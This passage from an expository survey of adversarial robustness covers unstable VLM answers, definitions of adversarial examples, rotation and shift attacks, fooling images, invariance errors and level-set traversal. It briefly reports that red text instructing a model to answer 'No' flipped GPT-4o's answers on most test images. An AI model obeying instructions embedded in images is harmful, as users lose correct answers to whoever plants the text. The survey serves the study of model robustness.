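
Confident answers can also be fragile in practice. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but changed its answer to "no" when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. The probability of "yes" swung widely as the shift varied, so the change wasn't just a small move across the boundary between "yes" and "no".

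The same study offers some support for the agreement argument. Models were far more likely to answer a question correctly when their answers stayed the same across many altered versions of it. Rosenfeld and colleagues could also use the stability of small open models' answers to predict which questions much larger models would answer correctly. Agreement across many versions of an input is therefore evidence, though not proof, that the answer is right.

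### Hard to fool as a definition

The fourth step relies on the idea that a robust model is hard to fool. This idea can serve as a definition of robustness by itself, but it requires a broader notion of an adversarial example than Carlini and Wagner's. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term while helping to write the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. He now prefers to apply it to any input an attacker has designed to make a model err.

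Goodfellow points out three features of this definition. The input need not be a slightly altered copy of a clean image. A mistake is a departure from correct behaviour, and human judgement may be only the best available approximation of correct behaviour. The attack need not succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gives a reason for separating mistakes from human judgement. If a mistake meant disagreeing with people, nobody could construct an adversarial example that fools people.

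Goodfellow acknowledges that the field has no standard definition, and the narrow one is still used, for example in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026). *SoK* (2024), which analyses what attackers know about their targets, has terms for both ideas. It calls any input crafted to cause a wrong answer an adversarial example, and one that the attacker made from a benign sample a "grounded" adversarial example.

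Gilmer and colleagues adopt Goodfellow's wording and ask what real attackers are free to do. They distinguish five cases:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
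| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing example fits the agreement argument well because pirates crop the video or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the match. A filter that recognises the match only within a small ℓ∞ distance of the original gives little protection.

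A short exchange on the forum LessWrong shows why the choice of definition matters. *The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019) describes two models with independent errors, one 99% accurate and the other 99.9%. Someone with access to both can search for inputs on which they disagree. The more accurate model will be right on about 10 of every 11 such inputs, because 0.01 × 0.999 is about ten times 0.99 × 0.001, and each of those 10 fools the weaker model. John_Maxwell concludes that solving adversarial examples seems essentially equivalent to achieving 100% accuracy on every problem.

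A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that this argument applies too broadly. A perfect cat detector is better than one that also labels close-ups of the sun "cat", but in Gurkenglas's view those close-ups are not adversarial examples, because they are far from any likely starting image. John_Maxwell replied that any input counts as one if somebody can deliberately use it to make the classifier err.

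The detector violates condition (ii) because it labels suns as cats, and the distance between the two kinds of picture doesn't affect this. It might still pass every perturbation-bound test on ordinary cat photographs. For a security engineer who must keep suns out of a cat database, the broad definition is the relevant one. But Gurkenglas's distinction is also useful, because a model that has never learned about suns has a different defect from one that recognises a panda but misclassifies it after an invisible change. If we call both failures of robustness without distinguishing them, "robustness" means little more than accuracy.

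Confidence has a clearer role if a model may decline to answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which a model had to achieve high accuracy and coverage on ordinary data while making no "confident mistakes" on adversarial inputs of any kind. Low-confidence wrong answers would not count against it. Shrinking all the scores could therefore remove confident mistakes, but it would also lower confidence in correct answers and so reduce coverage. A model that never gives a confident answer would fail for that reason, and the constant classifier would fail because it is inaccurate on ordinary data.

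Robustness within a perturbation bound does not make a model hard to fool in this broad sense. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that is not limited to small perturbations of existing images. The attack fooled classifiers that were robust to perturbations, and it adapted to defeat models trained against it.

### Rotations and shifts

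Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested whether training a network against small pixel changes also protects it against rotations and shifts. Using MNIST and CIFAR-10, they rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each image and counted the network as correct only if it classified the image correctly under all of them.

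| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, against ℓ∞ changes | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| MNIST, against rotations and shifts | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ changes | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, against rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |

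On MNIST, training against pixel changes made the network far worse at handling rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10 it helped by about three percentage points, but the network still misclassified some rotated or shifted version of almost every image. Cropped corners don't explain these failures. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on images with a black border, which kept the whole image in the frame, and its accuracy still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%.

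The attack works without access to the network's weights. Trying ten random combinations per image reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.13%. Following the gradient, the standard approach for pixel changes, reduced it only to 62.69%, because the loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, also tested the reverse, whether robustness to rotations and shifts protects against pixel changes. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

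| Training | Unaltered images | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.68% | 0.00% | 25.94% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 84.92% | 53.01% | 18.51% |
| Against rotations and shifts | 94.91% | 0.00% | 81.98% |
| Alternating between attacks | 83.65% | 49.45% | 76.01% |

The network trained on rotations and shifts labeled most images correctly even after large natural changes, but the pixel attack made it misclassify every image. This is direct evidence against treating agreement on dissimilar inputs as a sign of general robustness. Alternating between attacks during training gave one network much of both kinds of protection, but combining a rotation and shift with a pixel change still reduced its accuracy to 35.33%.

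*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) explains how the two kinds can conflict. In its artificial task, one strong pixel usually reveals the class, and many weak pixels are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak pixels, each averaging +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

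An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value by 0.04 reverses the sign of the sum's average, and accuracy falls to about 2%. A model that relies on the strong pixel resists this attack because that pixel barely changes. But such a model depends on the pixel's position, which a rotation or shift can change. A model that ignores every position the strong pixel could occupy resists rotations and shifts but depends on the weak pixels.

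Tramèr and Boneh prove that as the number of possible positions grows, no model's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, can be much below one half, which the constant classifier already achieves. They caution that real images are much more complex than this task. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, defending against several kinds of change at once usually raised the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with defending against one.

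Two other papers offer evidence on whether the conflict is general. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) trained networks on images that kept only the patterns useful to a network robust to pixel changes. These networks were no better at handling spatial attacks. However, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that building rotation and scale into a network's architecture made it more accurate under small-perturbation attacks without any adversarial training. The conflict may therefore depend on how a network acquires its tolerance of rotation.

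### Newer models

Training on billions of images has not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight camera turn by moving the frame one pixel across a larger image. If an attacker could choose the direction, DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, still assigned the same label to 93.45% of images. They also used DINOv2's representation to find each image's closest match among 1,300 others of the same class, and the match stayed the same for only 62.42% of images. This second test is strict because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal matches. Still, a model can satisfy condition (i) on labels much more often than its representation stays stable.

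Some methods make the inputs more alike before they reach the model. Shifman and Weiss apply a fixed scoring rule that usually picks the same crop from an image and its shifted copy. This raised DINOv2's label agreement to 98.68% but lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, try many transformed versions of an image and keep the most typical one, which improved robustness to rotation and lighting without retraining.

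Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions about 560 images. At least one shift of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini's for 17%. Rotations of 30 degrees in either direction changed their answers for 15% and 16% of the images, respectively. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because rotating an image could change the correct answer to questions such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, which the benchmark includes. Red text across the image, such as an instruction to answer "No", changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 92% of the images.

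In the most recent test, from *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether rotating one image could produce another. The table shows how often two models recognised a rotated copy and how often they correctly rejected a different image.

| Images | GPT-5.2, copies | GPT-5.2, different images | Gemini-2.5-Pro, copies | Gemini-2.5-Pro, different images |
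|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 100% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Sketches of objects | 84.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70.2% | 80.9% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 95.1% | 78.6% | 100% |

A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rejected every different photograph but recognised only 0.5% of the rotated copies. It answered "no" to almost everything, much like the classifier that gives every input its own label.

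Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising familiar objects than on geometry. The drop from photographs to sketches supports this, as does the models' better performance when asked whether two images contained the same object. GPT-5.2's results on characters fit less well, because it recognised rotated copies of familiar printed letters less often than those of characters from a set of scripts, many of them rare. It also accepted more false matches on those scripts, so part of the difference may be that it answered "yes" more readily.

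## When agreement is a mistake: invariance errors

A model that accepts a false match, as GPT-5.2 did with some handwritten characters, treats two different things as the same. A classifier makes this invariance error when it gives one label to inputs that need different ones. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave an early and extreme demonstration with images that meant nothing to people but that networks labelled with near certainty.

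### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues found these images with an evolutionary search. The search stored the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked a stored image, altered it at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the network gave the new one higher confidence. One version altered pixels directly. Another altered a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns.

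Both versions quickly produced meaningless images that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, although that network misclassified only 0.94% of real test digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with directly altered pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

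Many of the patterned images contained something typical of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only what separates the classes but has to divide the whole input space among them. The region it labels "baseball" can therefore extend far beyond photographs of baseballs.

Retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images cut the ImageNet network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but on MNIST fifteen rounds of retraining didn't help. The ImageNet network had partly learned to detect the style of the images. It also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula.

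Later networks still classify meaningless images with high confidence. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. The images from an ordinary network, and from one with 43.21% accuracy under attack, still looked like noise. The most robust network they illustrate, with 71.07% accuracy under attack, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but its images for the other classes were less recognisable.

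They also tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. Real photographs typically score a similarity of about 0.3 with a short description such as "an image of a cat". The search found noise that scored at least 0.6 with "a photo of a bedroom", and also with a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many directions the accepted images vary in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the main directions, their measure is

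(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals k if the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for images accepted by an ordinary network, and about 250 for images accepted by the most robust networks. The search starts from noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as confidence passes 90%, so a high figure partly reflects the starting point. It still indicates that noise images tend to lie close to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat.

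### Two kinds of error

A fooling image has no correct label, so the fault lies in the model's confidence rather than in its choice of class. The errors defined here involve two inputs that both have a true class. Suppose the model labels x correctly, and x′ is an altered version of x:

- **Sensitivity error:** c(x′) = c(x), but h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- **Invariance error:** c(x′) ≠ c(x), but h(x′) = h(x)

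GoogLeNet made a sensitivity error, a violation of condition (i) from the previous section, when it labelled the panda a gibbon. If a few added strokes turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 and a model still answers "3", it has made an invariance error, a violation of condition (ii).

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions of robustness count an invariance error as a success, while the error-region definition counts both kinds of error as failures. A constant classifier can make only invariance errors.

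*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) requires x′ to lie within a distance ε of x. Without this limit, any picture of another digit that the model mislabels as 8 would count as an attack on a picture of an 8. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) sets no limit on distance but also studies a stricter kind of agreement, in which the two inputs must produce the same scores or the same activations in some layer.

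As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, the same misclassified input can be a sensitivity error or an invariance error, depending on which input the attacker started from. If a model labels a picture of a terrier "goose", that is a sensitivity error when the attacker started from a correctly labelled terrier and an invariance error when they started from a goose. The distinction still matters in testing, because a search from one starting point can miss failures that a search from another would find.

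Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, show this with 500-dimensional points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 coordinates, and it answers "outer" if the result exceeds a threshold between the two radii. It classifies nearly all test points correctly.

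If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all its omitted coordinates, adding 0.83 to one of them moves the point to a distance of √(1² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.3, onto the outer sphere. The classifier still measures a distance of 1 and labels the point "inner", which is an invariance error. Moving a point around the outer sphere can instead cause a sensitivity error. Once enough of the point's length lies in the omitted coordinates, the measured distance falls below the threshold and the classifier labels the point "inner", even though it is still on the outer sphere.

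Neither attack works when it starts from the other sphere. The classifier computes a value of at most 1 for any point on the inner sphere, so it always labels these points correctly. A sensitivity attack on inner points finds no errors, and neither does an invariance attack that moves outer points to the inner sphere. Both kinds of error occur because the classifier is missing ten coordinates.

### New content with the same scores

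An ordinary network discards information at many layers, which makes it hard to tell what its scores leave out. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues experimented with an invertible network, whose final layer has as many numbers as the input. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the scores. The rest, which the researchers call nuisance variables, do not affect the choice of label. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network of the time.

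If s(x) denotes the scores, n(x) the nuisance variables and F⁻¹ the inverse of the network, the attack takes the scores from image A and everything else from image B:

x′ = F⁻¹( s(A), n(B) )

The result looked like B but had exactly A's scores, so the network gave it A's label and A's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues found that they could combine almost any content with any set of scores. The Borsuk–Ulam argument guarantees identical scores only for some pair of grey block patterns, whereas these images looked close to natural photographs.

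The effect also appeared outside invertible networks. Jacobsen and colleagues ran a gradient search on an ordinary ResNet-152, much like the representation matching of Engstrom and colleagues, and could closely match one image's scores using an image of something else.

### Why they blame the cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It rewards scores that predict the training labels, so once the scores do this well, the network gains nothing by using further evidence.

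Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Because the network is invertible, the scores s and the nuisance variables n together contain everything the image x reveals about its class y:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The last term is the information about the class that n adds once s is known. Training with cross-entropy increases the first term on the right. When s alone determines the class, the last term is zero, but n may still contain enough information to determine the class on its own.

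The shiftMNIST dataset illustrates the danger. In one version, every training digit has an extra pixel whose position reveals the class. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and this pixel supplies all of them. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without using the digit's shape. In the other version, the background texture reveals the class during training but is unrelated to it at test time.

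Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the class from n. With p_s for the probability that the scores give to the correct class and p_n for the probability from the second classifier, the new loss is

−log p_s + log p_n

The network minimises this quantity while the second classifier maximises it. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second rewards the network for removing class information from n. If the network removes all of that information, swapping the nuisance variables of two images should change their style but not their class. A further term, added for stability, fits n to a simple probability distribution.

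Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if n contains no information about the class, the scores s keep all the available class information when the data change. The proof assumes that the change does not make n more informative about the class, and that s and n together do not contain class information that neither contains alone. In practice, the second classifier must also be good at predicting the class from n, because a weak one could fail even if n still contained class information.

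The table shows the error rates on shiftMNIST test images without the misleading clue. All three networks had error rates of at most 0.53% when the clue was present.

| Network and loss | Extra pixel removed | Background textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

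With the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error rate by about 22 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. On ordinary MNIST, exchanging nuisance variables after training with the new loss changed a digit's style but not its identity. The results support the claim that cross-entropy permits excessive invariance. But the error rate after removing one pixel was still high, at 35%, so either cross-entropy is only part of the cause or the new training only partly worked.

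### Two true classes in one ball

Standard training against perturbations can require invariance errors, and it adds no penalty for them. Suppose two inputs x and x′ lie within ε of each other but have different true labels, c(x) ≠ c(x′). If a model h is constant on the ball of radius ε around x, then h(x) = h(x′), so h is wrong on at least one of the two inputs.

In the earlier threshold task, the true class changes from "below" to "above" at 0.5. With x = 0.48 and ε = 0.05, the ball runs from 0.43 to 0.53. A model that answers "below" throughout the ball is right about x but wrong from 0.50 to 0.53, and one that answers "above" throughout is wrong about x. Certifying that the model answers "below" on the whole ball therefore also proves that it makes invariance errors.

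The conflict disappears if ε is smaller than the distance from x to the nearest input of another true class, here 0.02. But most of the class lies outside a ball that small. The input 0.2 is also "below", and a model can be constant within 0.02 of 0.48 and still label 0.2 "above". A ball around 0.48 that reached 0.2 would have a radius of 0.28 and would also extend to 0.76, well into the other class.

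Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the true labelling if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Ordinary distance is not aligned even on the threshold task, since 0.48 is closer to 0.5 than to 0.2. If a distance is misaligned at x, no single radius around x rules out both kinds of error. A small radius allows sensitivity errors on distant members of the class, and a large one forces invariance errors. A perfect model makes neither error, but robustness within a ball is not enough to identify it.

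Finding an aligned distance is provably as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

### Digits that people read differently

To test whether this conflict affects real models, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations.

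Their program took a test digit, such as an 8, and searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the 8 to resemble that match while staying within a distance limit. For one set of 100 images, the limit was on the number of altered pixels, and the successful images had a median of 25 altered pixels. For other sets, the limit was an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

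Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original one.

| Limit on the alteration | Automated images that changed people's label | Hand-made images that changed people's label |
|---|---|---|
| Number of altered pixels | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

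Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certificate from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. The certificate guarantees that the model keeps the correct original label on 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the automated images at that distance, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels on only about 60% of the images (60% in the paper's introduction, 63% in its detailed results). On the hand-made images, its labels matched people's on 12%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

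The certificate was mathematically correct. The agreement figures of 63% and 12% are exactly the shares of images left after removing the 37% and 88% whose label people changed. Any model that kept the original label on every image would score about the same, so these figures reflect the perturbation limit more than this model.

We can learn more about the effect of training by comparing models. The next table includes only the automated images whose label people changed, and shows how often each model's prediction matched the new label.

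| Model | Limited number of pixels | ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

ABS and Binary-ABS are models designed for robustness on MNIST. The ordinary network made many invariance errors, but every robust model made more. The samples are small, with 21 images in the 0.3 column, but the pattern is the same in all three columns. In a series of networks trained with ε from 0 to 0.4, those trained against larger perturbations also agreed with people less often.

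An MNIST model can become this robust by rounding pixels to black or white, as Binary-ABS does. Rounding removes most small changes, so they cannot affect the label. But it can also make a 1 and a 4 identical, as Jacobsen and colleagues noted in 2019. If the extra strokes of the 4 have a brightness of 0.4, a person can read them, but rounding at 0.5 erases them before the network receives the image.

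### How an over-robust model passes its tests

The model does well on the test images despite making so many errors near them, because MNIST contains no digits like the edited ones. The wide separation between digits that Yang and colleagues measured holds only within the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their edited images.

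An artificial task illustrates what the model learns instead. The first number in each input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1. Its sign is almost unrelated to the class in general, but the dataset's creators removed unusual inputs, and in the remaining data it matches the class 99% of the time.

A model that uses only the second number is about 99% accurate on this dataset, even if an attacker can change every number by up to 0.99, because a change of that size cannot reverse the sign of ±1. The same attacker can reverse the sign of the first number, which changes the true class but not the model's answer. By the standard test, this model is far more robust than one that uses the first number. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the count of bright pixels plays a similar role in MNIST. The count predicts the digit 8 fairly well and remains predictive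 under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but it does not determine whether a digit is an 8.

### From a goose to a terrier

The edited digits stay close to the originals, and the 2018 method for larger changes works exactly only on invertible networks. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a method for ordinary networks called Level Set Traversal. A level set contains all the inputs that receive the same confidence in a given class, like a contour line on a map. The method starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high:

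1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for "goose", which points in the direction that lowers confidence fastest.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, leaving Δ − (g·Δ/‖g‖²)·g.
4. Move the image by 1% of what remains.
5. Change each pixel value by up to 0.002 in the direction that raises confidence, to offset any loss.
6. Stop if confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

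For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and g = (3, 4), the part along g is (3/25)·(3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48), which leaves (0.64, −0.48). The remainder is at right angles to g, since 3 × 0.64 − 4 × 0.48 = 0, so a short step along it barely affects confidence. An image with 150,528 values loses only one direction of movement at each step, so it can usually keep approaching the target. If step 3 removed almost nothing, 400 steps would leave 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2% of the original difference.

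Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the method on about 1,000 ImageNet images with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of 0.008 per pixel value, or about two levels in an 8-bit image. The network still assigned them to the source class with high confidence.

The final image is an ordinary adversarial example of the terrier photograph, a slightly altered terrier that the network labels "goose". The new finding is that the network stays confident in "goose" along the straight line from the goose to the final image, with an average confidence of 0.96. For comparison, Balasubramanian and colleagues used standard attacks to give one image the label of another, and confidence in the shared label fell almost to zero on the line between those two images. They describe the high-confidence region around a source image as star-like,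 with arms that reach towards images of apparently every other class.

To measure how wide these regions are, they tested blends of three images from the triangle formed by a source image and two final images. The table gives the average confidence in the source class across these blends, and the share of blends whose confidence was no more than 0.1 below that of the source image.

| Network | Source image | Average over the triangle | Share within 0.1 of the source or higher |
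|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.56 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.68 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.59 | 43% |
| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.86 | 81% |
| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.75 | 0.89 | 99% |

Adversarial training widened the region for ResNet-50, and for the CIFAR-10 networks when measured relative to the source image's confidence. It did not clearly widen the region for DeiT-S, a transformer. The triangle is an imperfect measure of invariance errors because a blend of a goose and two other things often has no true class. The clear errors are near the corners, where the image looks like the target.

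Balasubramanian and colleagues judged that likeness with image-similarity measures and their own inspection, not with a panel of people. The likeness was weaker for the robust networks. The final images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 differed from their targets by up to about 0.75 in a single pixel value, and those for the robust DeiT-S contained visible traces of the source.

These results don't necessarily contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found that images with matching representations in robust networks tend to look alike. Matching a representation in ResNet-50 fixes 2,048 numbers, while holding confidence constant fixes only one, so many more images meet the second condition. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) adds some support for the earlier finding. Images that left a robust ResNet-50's response unchanged were easier to interpret, on average, than images that did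 the same for an ordinary one. However, interpretability was measured using other networks, and the robust network's images scored lower when those networks were ordinary than when they were robust.

Attacks that preserve the label may also be specific to one network. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) treats them as the reverse of classical attacks and reports that, in earlier tests on ImageNet, they transferred between architectures much less well than classical attacks did. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that much of a network's invariance is specific to that network.

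### Would a smaller or better-shaped set help?

The proof of conflict applies only if the ball around x contains an input of another true class. One could therefore keep the perturbation-bound definition and permit only changes that preserve the true class. The varying radii described earlier show that this is possible in principle. Under Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's rule, no protected region includes an input of another class. The region around 0.48, for example, runs only from 0.47 to 0.49, where every input is "below".

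The usual limits for photographs also seem small enough to avoid most of the problem. On CIFAR-10, where the usual training limit is 8/255, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, they cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people easily detect changes of 8/255 and argues that this limit may be too large, although people can notice that a picture has been altered and still recognize what it shows.

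Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was hardly visible. A model whose output is constant within that distance ignores both changes. Replacing or hiding a smaller object takes a smaller change. If hiding an object changes its pixel values by a root-mean-square of 0.3, the ℓ2 limit of 3.0 that Engstrom and colleagues used in training is enough to hide about 33 pixels, a patch of roughly 6 by 6.

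Reducing ε did not fully solve the problem on MNIST either, as even networks trained against ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 made more invariance errors on the edited digits than an ordinary network. The proof does not explain this, because those digits are 0.3 or 0.4 from the originals, well outside the training limit. It is an empirical finding about how these networks generalise and may not hold for other data.

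A better set of allowed changes would include large ones that preserve the class and exclude small ones that alter it. The result on aligned distances implies that fully distinguishing the two is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Partial rules are easier to find, such as that a slightly rotated 3 is still a 3, and the next section considers distances based on human judgement. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to training against ℓ∞ changes, their networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits, but those trained against large ℓ∞ changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

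Choosing a better perturbation set removes the *requirement* to make invariance errors, but it does not prevent them outside the set. Jacobsen et al. and Balasubramanian et al. tested ordinary networks with no training against perturbations, and these networks still gave the same scores or confidence to images of different things. Those images lie farther from the source image than any perturbation limit in common use, so a test confined to a ball around the image of a goose would miss the matching image of a terrier.

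## What counts as a close input

A test for robustness needs a rule for which inputs count as close, and changing that rule can change whether a model passes. For example, suppose a 224-by-224-pixel colour image shows vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, starting with a white column on the left. A toy classifier labels an image "A" if the average value in its first column is above 0.5, and "B" otherwise, so it labels this image "A".

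| Distance | Nearest image labelled "B" | Permitted change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | robust |
| ℓ2 | 13.0 | 3.0 | robust |
| Sideways shift in pixels | 1 | 3 | not robust |

The first column holds 224 × 3 = 672 values, and an attacker has to lower them by 0.5 on average to change the label. This requires an ℓ2 change of at least 0.5·√672 ≈ 13.0, more than four times the limit that Engstrom and colleagues used in training. But shifting the picture one pixel sideways also changes the label, because it turns the first column black. A viewer still sees the same stripes, as with the smaller striped image discussed earlier, although the shift has the largest possible ℓ2 size, about 388.

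### Comparing the model with an oracle

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017) proposed measuring closeness the way the source of the correct labels does. The paper calls this source the oracle. For photographs, the oracle is usually a group of people. For PDF files that may contain malware, it can be a virtual machine that runs the file to check.

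They divide both the model and the oracle into two steps, one that extracts features from the input and one that makes a simple decision based on them. Let d₁ be the distance between two inputs in the model's features, and d₂ the distance in the oracle's features. An adversarial example for x is then an input x′ with d₂(x, x′) below a small limit δ₂ that has the same label as x according to the oracle but a different one according to the model. A model is *strong-robust* if such pairs almost never occur. Their main theorem gives the condition for this:

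if d₂(x, x′) < δ₂, then d₁(x, x′) < δ₁

Two inputs that are close for the oracle must be close for the model. The theorem assumes that inputs within δ₁ of each other in the model's features almost always share a label. This is a strong assumption for a fixed δ₁, because it requires a gap in the data around the model's decision boundary.

A single unnecessary feature can break the condition. Suppose the oracle classifies inputs by the sign of x₁ alone, and the model classifies them by the sign of x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is nearly equal to x₁ throughout the data, the model makes no mistakes on that data. But an attacker can change (1, 1) to (1, −1.5), which reverses the sign of the sum. The two inputs differ by 2.5 in the second coordinate, but the distance between them is zero for the oracle. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks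 learn similar unnecessary features.

They distinguish four cases:

| Features the model uses | Strong-robust | Can be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the oracle's | yes | yes |
| All of the oracle's and some others | no | yes |
| Only some of the oracle's | yes | no |
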